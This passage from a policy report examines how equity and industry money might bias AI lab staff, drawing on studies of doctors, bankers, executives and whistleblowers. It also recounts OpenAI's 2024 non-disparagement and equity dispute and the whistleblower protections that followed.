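| Authors on heart drugs, supporters against critics (Stelfox and colleagues) | Any tie to a maker | about 40 |
| Authors on passive smoking (Barnes and Bero) | Tobacco industry affiliation | 88 |

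(The figure of 40 is calculated from the percentages above. The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison.)

The FDA chooses the members of its advisory committees, but a company can pay for patients who did well on its drug to travel to committee meetings and testify. PharmaVoice describes an analysis of 1,481 public testimonies at these meetings, in which 43 per cent came from speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest. More than a third of the reported conflicts involved travel and lodging. A patient whose life the drug saved would support it anyway, but she might not come to the meeting if the company didn't pay for her trip.

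Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that industry ties may go with relevant expertise, so a committee member with a tie could vote differently because she understands the drug better. Pham-Kanter's result counts somewhat against this explanation, since members who worked for several companies should be at least as expert and showed no clear bias. Stelfox and colleagues' figures fit it better, because every supporter of the heart drugs had a tie to some drug company, whatever it made, compared with 43 per cent of critics. Perhaps people who get on well with the industry in general also think well of its products.

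Yet prior agreement can't explain everything. Carey and colleagues saw the same doctors change their behavior after a payment, and at least one expert changed his written conclusion. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes an article that the tobacco company Philip Morris paid for. The consultant's draft called second-hand smoke an independent risk factor for cot death. After company executives commented, the published version described its role as "less well established". This was direct pressure from a client, though, rather than the subtle influence of owning shares.

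Payment can also distort a debate without changing anyone's mind. If a company funds only the scientists who agree with it, those scientists can run more studies, attend more meetings and train more students than the others. Equity could have a similar effect inside a lab by helping it keep and promote people who were optimistic before they joined.

### Industry money in AI research

AI companies' money and staff are also common in university research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had taken money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists, but a professor can accept a grant from Google without changing her conclusions.

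The companies' influence extends beyond grants. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. By 2021 industry built 96 per cent of the largest models. A professor who wants access to those models, or good jobs for her students, has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs even if she never takes their money.

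Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine learning papers for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). Only 1 per cent discussed possible negative effects. The papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies, but university authors rarely discussed harm either, so the neglect was probably common across the field.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compared research from five leading AI companies and six universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems after release, such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, persuasive or addictive features, and copyright.

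Studies of deployed products can embarrass the products' seller or help people sue it, so commercial interest could explain this choice of topics. But lab researchers have access to unreleased models, and many of them think that a future loss of control over AI is the greatest danger, so they might choose the same topics even if they owned no shares. None of these four studies compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI researchers on the same question, as Lundh and colleagues did for medicine.

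### What disclosure rules changed

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 required drug and device companies to report their payments to American doctors, and the government has published them since 2014. This gave researchers a lot of data, including the data used in the studies of meals and insulin. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda estimated in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021) that disclosure reduced payments by only about 2 per cent on average, and by less among the doctors who had been receiving the most.

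Some states had passed similar laws earlier. Pham-Kanter, Caleb Alexander and Kavita Nair found in *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (2012) that the laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on which drugs doctors chose. Both states gave the public only limited access to the reports, so the study did not fully test the effect of openness. Its result is still consistent with the coin-jar experiment, in which disclosure did not make advisers less biased.

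Limits on who may take part seem to have had more effect. FDA committee members normally can't join a meeting that could affect their finances, but the agency can grant waivers. A 2007 law restricted these waivers, and several studies reviewed by Gentilini and colleagues suggest that conflicts among members then became less common. Conflicts didn't fall similarly among public speakers, whom the FDA only encourages to disclose their interests. Congress loosened the rules for members in 2012.

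Rules can also miss important interests. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, argue that the FDA has paid too little attention to advisory committee members who represent patients or consumers and belong to groups that drug companies fund. The FDA's decisions about what counts as a conflict are also hard to check. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, calls for more openness about how the agency makes them.

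Thresholds for disclosure matter too. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) reports that two American science funders set theirs at $10,000 in annual income or 5 per cent of a company's equity. A percentage threshold alone would be useless at a large lab. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion at the listing, so even a co-founder with $20 billion of stock would not have had to disclose it.

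### How far lab staff resemble doctors

AI lab employees share the features that seem to make doctors and scientists vulnerable to financial bias. They are experts, the evidence they judge is often ambiguous, and most of them own part of the company whose product they are judging. They also have fewer outside checks than doctors, who need a licence and can be sued by their patients.

The people who rely on AI lab staff usually know less than the staff do, and this probably matters a lot. Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi studied births in California in *Physicians Treating Physicians* (2016). Where obstetricians stood to earn more from caesarean sections, they performed many more of them on ordinary patients, but hardly any more on patients who were doctors. Lab staff may likewise find it harder to downplay a danger to an outside evaluator who can run the same tests than to a legislator who can't.

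Lab staff also differ from doctors in ways that should reduce the bias. A urologist doesn't suffer the side effects of the treatment he recommends, whereas an AI researcher who underestimates a catastrophic risk could die from it. People also know where lab employees work, while readers of a medical review in the 1990s often didn't know who had paid its author. A legislator who hears from an OpenAI researcher can allow for her employer's interests, although he may not know whether she holds $1 million in shares or $100 million.

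The size of the stake is the hardest difference to allow for. An average Anthropic holding is worth more than two million times as much as one of the meals that DeJong and colleagues studied, but a doctor doesn't change her prescriptions to earn a $20 lunch. If the lunch changes what she prescribes, it is probably because she feels grateful or because the sales representative has an hour to make his case. Lab employees hear their company's case every working day, regardless of how it pays them.

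## Field studies of stock pay in finance and in ordinary companies

Economists can study stock pay directly in listed companies, which publish much of the data they need. Most of this research is about chief executives, who can move a share price on their own. Hardly any engineer at an AI lab can do that, so studies of ordinary staff, though fewer, are more relevant to most people at Anthropic and OpenAI.

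### Options and silence among ordinary staff

Misreporting profits usually inflates a company's share price, so employees with options gain as long as nobody exposes it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies use options to keep staff quiet. They examined 784 cases from shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, and compared these companies with others that nobody had accused, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). Posner (2016) gives the average grants.

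| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after exposure | 1.67% |
| Other companies | 1.62% |

These figures might well result from managers trying to buy silence, but the accused companies were already generous with options before the violations began. If the other companies' average was the same in those earlier years, 0.55 of the 0.87-point gap already existed then. The fall after exposure is also hard to interpret, because American companies generally cut back on options after 2006, when a new accounting rule made them count options as an expense.

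Call and colleagues also compared the accused companies with one another. Where an employee went to regulators or the media, the company had granted options on 1.37 per cent of its shares during the violation, compared with 2.44 per cent where nobody did. The options that staff already held covered 3.47 and 6.14 per cent of the shares. (Both grant figures are below the 2.49 per cent average for all accused companies, so they must come from a somewhat different sample or measure.)

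Company size alone could produce this pattern, because a large company has more employees who might report a problem and usually grants a smaller percentage of its shares. Culture could matter too. Athens CEO reports that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in stock, and people in such companies may be afraid to speak up regardless of how much stock they own. Rajgopal himself blamed fear of dismissal, not options, for employees' silence in the Wells Fargo scandal.

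The sums also look too small to buy much silence. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied large American companies in part of the same period. In three-quarters of them, the average employee's options were worth less than about $6,700. Few people would hide a fraud for that, though those closest to the accounts may have held far more. A response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Call and colleagues agree that it is circumstantial, since they couldn't observe why anyone spoke or kept quiet. But the average stake at Anthropic is about 6,500 times as large, so a motive that seems implausible in these companies could still be real at a lab.

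Options may also affect how ordinary staff do their jobs. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (Kip Holderness, Adrienna Huffman and Melissa Lewis-Western, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that companies that gave ordinary staff more options did more to inflate their short-term profits. They did this through business decisions, such as producing too much inventory or giving customers overly generous credit, rather than by changing accounting judgments. Ordinary staff are closer to such decisions than executives are. A lab employee who shortened a test so that a model could launch before the end of a quarter would be doing something similar.

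The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person's effort matters more to the share price. This pattern follows from the free-rider argument, so it makes a real effect of options more believable. The link was weaker where boards were more independent. The three researchers caution that the extra effort options encourage may outweigh the harm.

Owning shares could in principle make people more willing to report wrongdoing, because shareholders lose more when a fraud grows for years before it comes out. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents both this argument and the opposite one. Dyck and colleagues tested the first argument by treating employees with unusually large option holdings as shareholders with a motive to expose fraud. This didn't change their results, so they found no sign that options make employees more likely to report fraud.

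### Rewards for exposing fraud

Rewards for whistleblowers offer a cleaner test of whether money affects who speaks up. Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds that did not come out through the company's own governance, more than any other group. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator, exposed 7 per cent of these.

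Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The American government pays for a lot of healthcare, and under the False Claims Act people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that baseless lawsuits, regulation and flatter hierarchies did not explain the difference. Still, healthcare employees may feel a stronger duty to the public, which these checks would only partly account for.

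*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) makes a better comparison, using more than 5,000 lawsuits under the same Act and three appeals-court decisions that made whistleblowing pay better in some parts of the country but not in others. Appeals courts assign cases to judges at random, so the timing of the decisions probably had little to do with how much local companies were cheating. After the decisions, whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits in the affected districts. The government investigated the lawsuits for longer and a larger share ended in a settlement, so the extra cases weren't mainly baseless. Employees also didn't become less likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

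This is good causal evidence that money affects whether people speak up, although the effect was modest. But the money was a payment for speaking up, and people may respond differently to losing money they already think of as theirs.

Whistleblowers often pay a high price. Dyck and colleagues could name 17 of the employees in their sample, and 82 per cent of these said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. With data on up to 1,168 whistleblowers, Dey and colleagues found smaller lasting losses. Whistleblowers earned up to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues, or about 8.6 per cent, and could expect a reward of about $140,000. That would cover more than 20 years of lost income. (Dyck and colleagues give a much higher average reward of $46.7 million, but it comes from three successful cases against very large companies.)

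An expected reward of $140,000 would mean little to most lab employees. Share prices fell by about 20 per cent in the two days around the exposure of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. A fall of that size would cost the average Anthropic employee $8.8 million, more than 60 times the expected reward. A safety warning would probably do much less damage than news that past profits were false, but even a 1 per cent fall would cost the same employee about three times the reward.

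The SEC's own whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010, pays 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. Chicago Booth reports that the SEC received more than 52,000 tips in the programme's first ten years and paid more than $1.1 billion to 214 people. That averages about $5 million each, but only about one person was paid for every 240 tips. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent, so it may deter managers even if few employees collect. However, they inferred fraud from warning signs in companies' accounts, since nobody can observe all of it.

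Both programmes pay whistleblowers out of money the government collects from wrongdoers. A lab employee who showed that her company had lied to investors about safety might qualify. If she warned that a legally released model was dangerous, the government might have no penalty to pay her from.

### The private homes of mortgage bankers

Employees who recognise a danger should protect themselves from it even if they say nothing about it, unlike those who have persuaded themselves that it doesn't exist. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used this difference to study bankers before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had been turning mortgages, many very risky, into securities and selling them to investors. House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent.

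Cheng and colleagues took the names of mid-level managers in this business from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up their home purchases and sales in public records. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes during the boom, or at least avoided buying more. The study compared them with stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and with lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

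The managers bought more housing, particularly second homes and more expensive replacements for their existing homes. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of either comparison group. Managers who worked on the selling side, or at firms whose shares later did badly, made especially poor investments.

Large bonuses could explain some of the purchases. But the analysts worked for similar firms and probably also had good years, and the managers' purchases weren't clearly more cautious relative to their incomes. Many managers resold their homes in 2007–2009, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the rest of each household's finances, and some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing stocks. The managers' home purchases also don't show what they thought of the risky mortgages that poorer people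 were taking out.

In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that property lawyers, who knew housing well but didn't sell mortgage securities, did better with their own homes than the managers did. This is weak evidence that some people could have known prices would fall.

The study is strong evidence that many people selling a dangerous product sincerely believed in the market behind it, but it doesn't show that their pay caused the belief. Optimists about housing may have chosen careers in mortgage finance, and the managers worked with colleagues who made the same arguments. Lab staff have all three reasons for optimism: their pay, their colleagues and their own choice of employer.

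Lab employees' beliefs are harder to infer from their personal finances than mortgage bankers' beliefs. A mortgage banker who expected a crash had good reason not to buy a second home. A lab employee who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may still keep her shares, because they could become very valuable before it happens and the money from selling them would be no use to her afterwards. Her retirement savings might be more revealing, since someone who thinks she'll probably die within ten years has less reason to save for old age.

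Employees in ordinary companies often put too much faith in their employer's shares. In *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001), Shlomo Benartzi examined how American employees invested their own retirement contributions. Employees put about 10 per cent of these contributions into their company's shares where those shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and about 40 per cent where they had done best. The shares that employees favoured did no better than the others afterwards. These employees also took a large risk, because they could lose their job and their savings together if the company failed.

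The employees in Benartzi's study had chosen to buy the shares, so their holdings reflected their optimism and may not have caused it. But the finding suggests that a rising share price makes employees more confident in their company. Anthropic's longer-serving staff have repeatedly seen their confidence in the company rewarded.

### Bank chiefs who lost their own money

The executives who ran the banks also seem to have been surprised. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) compared bank CEOs' pay before the crisis with their banks' performance during it. Banks whose CEOs' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse, although they should have done better if poor incentives had caused the crisis. Banks that paid their CEOs more in options, or a larger share of their pay in cash bonuses,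 did no worse than others.

The bank chiefs didn't reduce their shareholdings before the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they had hedged against a fall in the share price. They lost huge sums as a result. People who knew that their bank was about to collapse would hardly have held on to their shares, so most of the chiefs probably misjudged the danger rather than cynically ignoring it.

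That is somewhat reassuring to anyone who suspects that lab leaders secretly know their models are dangerous and are selling their shares in time. But equity may still have distorted their judgment, because executives who sincerely believed something false through motivated reasoning would also keep their shares.

Bank chiefs may also have kept their shares because selling in a hurry would alarm investors. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann studied executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that failed in 2008. Bonuses and earlier share sales had brought these executives large sums before the collapse, so they could lose most of their remaining shares and still come out far ahead. The researchers therefore concluded that the structure of the executives' pay might still have influenced the risks they took.

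When a bank fails, lenders and taxpayers may bear much of the loss, so a chief executive who serves shareholders well could take risks that are bad for everyone else. That might explain why closer alignment with shareholders didn't help.

### Executives' options and unsafe products

One study of chief executives comes closer to the question of safety than research on financial losses does. Boards grant stock options partly to overcome executives' natural caution, as Gilroy (2015) explains in a University of Notre Dame article. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, tested whether options also lead to more unsafe products. According to Public Citizen, they studied companies in two industries that the FDA regulates closely, and measured options as a share of the chief executive's total pay over two years.

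Companies that relied more on options to pay their chief executives were more likely to recall a product later, and had more recalls. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a press report that raising options from 25 to 75 per cent of a chief executive's pay was associated with a 35 per cent higher probability of a recall (for example, 13.5 per cent instead of 10 per cent).

Boards may give more options to executives they expect to launch many new products, and new products are more likely to need recalling. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling. Some companies with few recalls may therefore have been hiding defects.

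The link was weaker for founders and long-serving CEOs. This matters for the AI labs because Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are both co-founders. Wowak and colleagues didn't study restricted stock, whose holders can lose money when a risk goes wrong. Anthropic's older options behave almost like shares, so the study is a poor guide to how those options affect their holders.

Pressure to meet profit forecasts may endanger employees too. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), found higher workplace injury rates at American companies that only just met analysts' forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending. The study didn't measure managers' shareholdings, but missing a forecast usually lowers the share price, so managers who own shares have a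 direct interest in meeting it. A lab could similarly meet a launch date by overworking its testers or cutting back their tests.

### What executives do when their shares vest

Most of these studies can't tell whether stock pay changed people's behaviour or whether companies that pay in stock were different to begin with. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) addresses this by using scheduled vesting to predict executives' share sales. An executive who is about to sell shares cares more about today's price, but she also chooses when to sell, and may do so because she already knows that the company's prospects are poor. Vesting dates avoid this problem because the company set them several years earlier.

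Edmans and colleagues compared executives at the 25th and 75th percentiles for predicted stock sales. Research spending grew more slowly at the companies of executives with larger predicted sales, by an amount equal to 4.6 per cent of the average ratio of research spending to assets. In an earlier version of the study, they found similar effects on a broader measure of investment. They also found that when more stock vested, companies tended to give more positive earnings guidance and analysts tended to raise their forecasts in the same quarter. So executives seem to invest less in the future and encourage optimism when they will soon be able to sell their stock.

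*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans and three co-authors, 2018) found a similar pattern in the timing of news. Companies released more of the news whose timing they control in months when the chief executive's shares vested, and executives often sold shares soon afterwards.

If lab executives behave the same way, they should prefer to announce impressive models and large contracts shortly before they can sell, and to delay worrying test results. They might also trim work that costs money now and brings benefits after the sale, such as long-term safety research, where outsiders would struggle to notice a 5 per cent cut.

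At Anthropic, the founders have the most control over spending and announcements, so the temptation to raise the share price should matter most when their own lock-up ends in late 2027, or at the partial release about six months earlier. Most other employees must schedule their sales in advance, so they will know when a high share price would help them most.

In a tender offer, the company and the buyers agree on a price beforehand, so the temptation to show good news should come during negotiations. After that, sellers mainly need to avoid news bad enough to make the buyers withdraw. Ordinary employees also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company until the sale is over, because the company decides who may take part. Public criticism and resignations should therefore be rarer just before a tender offer and more common just after it. OpenAI and Anthropic have held only about ten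 such sales between them, so chance could easily produce this pattern or hide a real one.

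## The contracts: OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 dispute

An employee who hopes to sell shares in the next tender offer has a reason to stay on good terms with her company, even if nobody says so. Until May 2024, OpenAI made this incentive explicit by asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and warning them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

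### From resignation to signature

OpenAI's employees held their profit participation units through Aestas Management Company, which held an interest in Aestas, LLC. The main rules are in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Sam Altman signed as chief executive on 10 April 2023. Grants vested over four years with a one-year cliff. Nobody could transfer units without the company's consent.

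Suppose a researcher resigned in early 2024 with $5 million of vested units. She lost her unvested units on her last day. Under the Aestas agreement, she then had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, in a form acceptable to the company, or OpenAI would cancel her vested units too. If an employee died, the estate had to sign. OpenAI (2024) repeated this condition in its separation letter to people who resigned.

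In a general release, a former employee normally gives up the right to sue over anything that has already happened. The clause in the Aestas agreement mentions only legal claims. But the release OpenAI sent her also included a promise not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about the company to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date, and a statement can be derogatory even if it is true.

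She also had to keep the terms of the release secret from everyone except her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, and she was liable if any of them disclosed the terms. If OpenAI could show that she had broken these promises, it could take back her equity and recover its legal costs. She received nothing in return for signing except the vested units she already had.

She had seven days to sign the release before it became void. Vox obtained emails in which two departing employees asked for more time. An OpenAI representative told one that the company required a signature within seven days, and another representative warned the other employee that not signing "could impact your equity".

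The release still allowed her to give information to government agencies and to use her rights under federal labour law, for example to discuss working conditions with colleagues. A technical paper on a flaw in one of OpenAI's models might not have counted as an attempt to harm the company's reputation, but few people would want to risk $5 million by publishing one.

She could still lose her units after signing. OpenAI could remove a former employee from Aestas if it decided in good faith that her continued membership would seriously harm the company. It could then cancel her units and demand back any profits it had paid on them. The clause appears to be narrower than Vox's description of it as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed, because dismissal alone isn't among the grounds for cancellation.

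OpenAI could also buy out any former employee at any time for the fair market value of her units, and she would then miss any later growth. OpenAI's valuation rose from just over $80 billion in early 2024 to $852 billion in 2026, roughly tenfold before allowing for newly issued shares.

CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that some former staff feared OpenAI could buy back their units for $0, the value they'd had to declare to the tax authorities whenever they received units. OpenAI replied that it had never bought units back at that price. A zero value is normal for a new claim on future profits, because the claim would pay nothing if the company closed on the day of the grant.

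OpenAI also decided who could take part in each tender offer, how much they could sell and at what price. A former employee it excluded would keep her units but have no ordinary way to sell them.

A court might have refused to enforce the ban on disparagement. A contract normally requires each side to give something of value, and the researcher could have argued that the units were already hers and that she had agreed only to release her legal claims. But even a legally weak threat could deter her from criticising OpenAI. If she thought the company had a one-in-ten chance of winning, criticising it would cost her $500,000 on average. She would also have to go through an arbitration in which the loser normally paid the winner's lawyers.

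### May 2024

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, both resigned. Outsiders wondered why people leaving OpenAI's safety teams said so little about the company. On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, believed he had lost his equity as a result.

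An OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was one, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said that OpenAI had never used it and that he hadn't known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

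On 22 May Vox published documents that made this account harder to believe. Kwon had signed the separation letter as general counsel, together with Diane Yoon, the vice-president for personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman's signature appeared three times on the last page of the Aestas agreement. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and did not get a direct answer.

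Altman may still have been telling the truth. His signature makes him responsible for the provision, as he accepted, but doesn't prove he had read it. The agreement is more than 50 pages long, the provision was already several years old, and chief executives sign many documents their lawyers have written.

It is much less plausible that nobody senior knew. OpenAI's representatives were warning departing employees about their equity that same spring. Kwon himself said his team had found the problem weeks before Piper's report. During those weeks, former employees still believed they could lose all the equity they had earned if they criticized the company.

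OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled vested equity has held up better. Vox documented threats, and one person who thought he had lost his units, but no cancellations. This matters more for judging how OpenAI treated its former staff than for judging why they were silent, because anyone who believed the threat had the same reason to say nothing whether or not OpenAI would have carried it out.

Vox also found that OpenAI changed its threat after one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI sent him new documents warning that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept his units but been unable to sell them, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

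The company gave way on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. In the memo, which CNBC also saw, it promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the terms that stopped people from recruiting its staff.

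OpenAI did not release former employees from mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage them. People who leave after a serious dispute, or who negotiate through a lawyer, are probably more likely to have such an agreement, and some of them may have had the most to say. Bloomberg reports that the release covered a majority of past employees, which suggests that others remained bound.

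### Who could sell

The letters of 23 May left open who could join a share sale. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI had held three tender offers, and that former employees usually sold months after current ones. In at least two of the sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. Former employees who had joined competitors could sell only in separate private deals.

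OpenAI said it made these rules because it didn't want to delay the sale for current staff, and because it wanted to know how much they would sell before it committed to terms for others. By law, it also had to give all the buyers and sellers in one tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced dealings with Microsoft. OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep such information from a rival's employees. But the rules also meant that a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic might find it harder to sell the equity she had earned.

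Lawyers told CNBC that penalising people for joining a competitor could be illegal, particularly in California. They also pointed to a federal ban on non-compete agreements due to take effect that September, but a Texas court struck it down in August.

Later in June OpenAI changed its policy, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports.

| | Earlier sales | Policy from June 2024 |
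|---|---|---|
| Limit for former staff | $2 million in at least two sales, against $10 million for current staff | Same limit as current staff |
| Former staff at competitors | Separate private deals | Same tender offer as other former staff |
| Forced buyout at fair market value | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it |
| More shares on offer than buyers want | Not reported | Current staff sell first |

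OpenAI soon applied the policy. In December 2024 SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from about 400 current and former employees, who together held $2 billion of eligible stock, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024). Each could sell up to $10 million, but OpenAI guaranteed that limit only to current employees. If everyone had tried to sell as much as possible, former employees would have borne the whole $400 million shortfall, and some could have been restricted to selling as little as $2 million, the old limit.

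Goldman points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify for this sale if they still held OpenAI stock. Under the earlier rules, OpenAI would have put them in the separate category for competitors.

The reported changes did not include a promise never to exclude critics from tender offers. That summer, five senators asked OpenAI to give up any remaining means of penalising employees who raised concerns publicly, such as excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI replied that it would not cancel vested equity, but did not say whether it would give up other penalties. It had told CNBC that everyone eligible had been offered the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving, but the company decides who is eligible.

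Being excluded from OpenAI's share sales would matter more now than in 2024, because the company still hasn't listed its shares. Someone it had shut out of every sale since then would have become far richer on paper without being able to spend the gains. Neither Vox nor CNBC reported such a case.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) gives their lawyers' objections. The lawyers objected that OpenAI had banned disparagement without exempting reports to the SEC, required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, barred them from disclosing agreements that themselves broke securities law, and made them give up the rewards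 that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

The release that Vox published supports some of these claims better than others. In one paragraph, OpenAI allowed former employees to give information to any state or federal agency, but in another it forbade them to disclose confidential information without the written consent of its chief operating officer, with no exception for regulators. A lawyer might conclude that the general permission took priority, but an engineer with seven days to sign could easily have concluded that she needed OpenAI's approval before contacting the SEC.

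The release also required her to give up any money from a case that a government agency brought on her behalf. She could have thought this included the SEC's rewards for whistleblowers. The complaint may also rest on other contracts, since staff signed separate confidentiality agreements when they joined.

The whistleblowers' lawyer told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper couldn't establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The complaint's claims therefore remain allegations by one side's lawyers.

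Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements and for the number of employees who had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. That number would have shown whether staff thought they needed OpenAI's consent. The same day, Altman responded publicly that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity in May, according to Press Herald (2024). Kwon had just given the five senators a similar assurance on non-disparagement, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports.

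### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged on the internet forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since the beginning of June. Some agreements had left it unclear whether people could reveal that they had signed. McCandlish said they could, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

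He also said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. If that's correct, its employees had much less to lose. Someone who wanted to speak freely might give up an extra three months' pay offered as severance, while the imaginary OpenAI researcher had to risk $5 million she had already earned. Anthropic was still paying for silence, though, and people who weren't sure they could mention the agreement could hardly warn the public about it.

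### What the law protects

In 2024, American law protected employees who reported many kinds of lawbreaking, but gave much less protection to those who warned of a danger that broke no law. California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and from punishing them for doing so. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

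SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It would cover an engineer who tests models before release, but probably not a salesperson who saw her results. Employees must be warning of a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not protect them if they take their warning to a newspaper.

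SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't mention equity. Cancelling an employee's vested shares because she made a protected report would very probably count as retaliation, and excluding her from a tender offer might too. But a company could probably ask her for a lifelong promise not to criticise it in public, as long as it left her free to report to the authorities. OpenAI's 2024 release already allowed such reports, at least in one of its paragraphs.

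In May 2025 Grassley and senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, the bill would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. Employees could not sign these rights away, and those who won a case could get their jobs back with double back pay.

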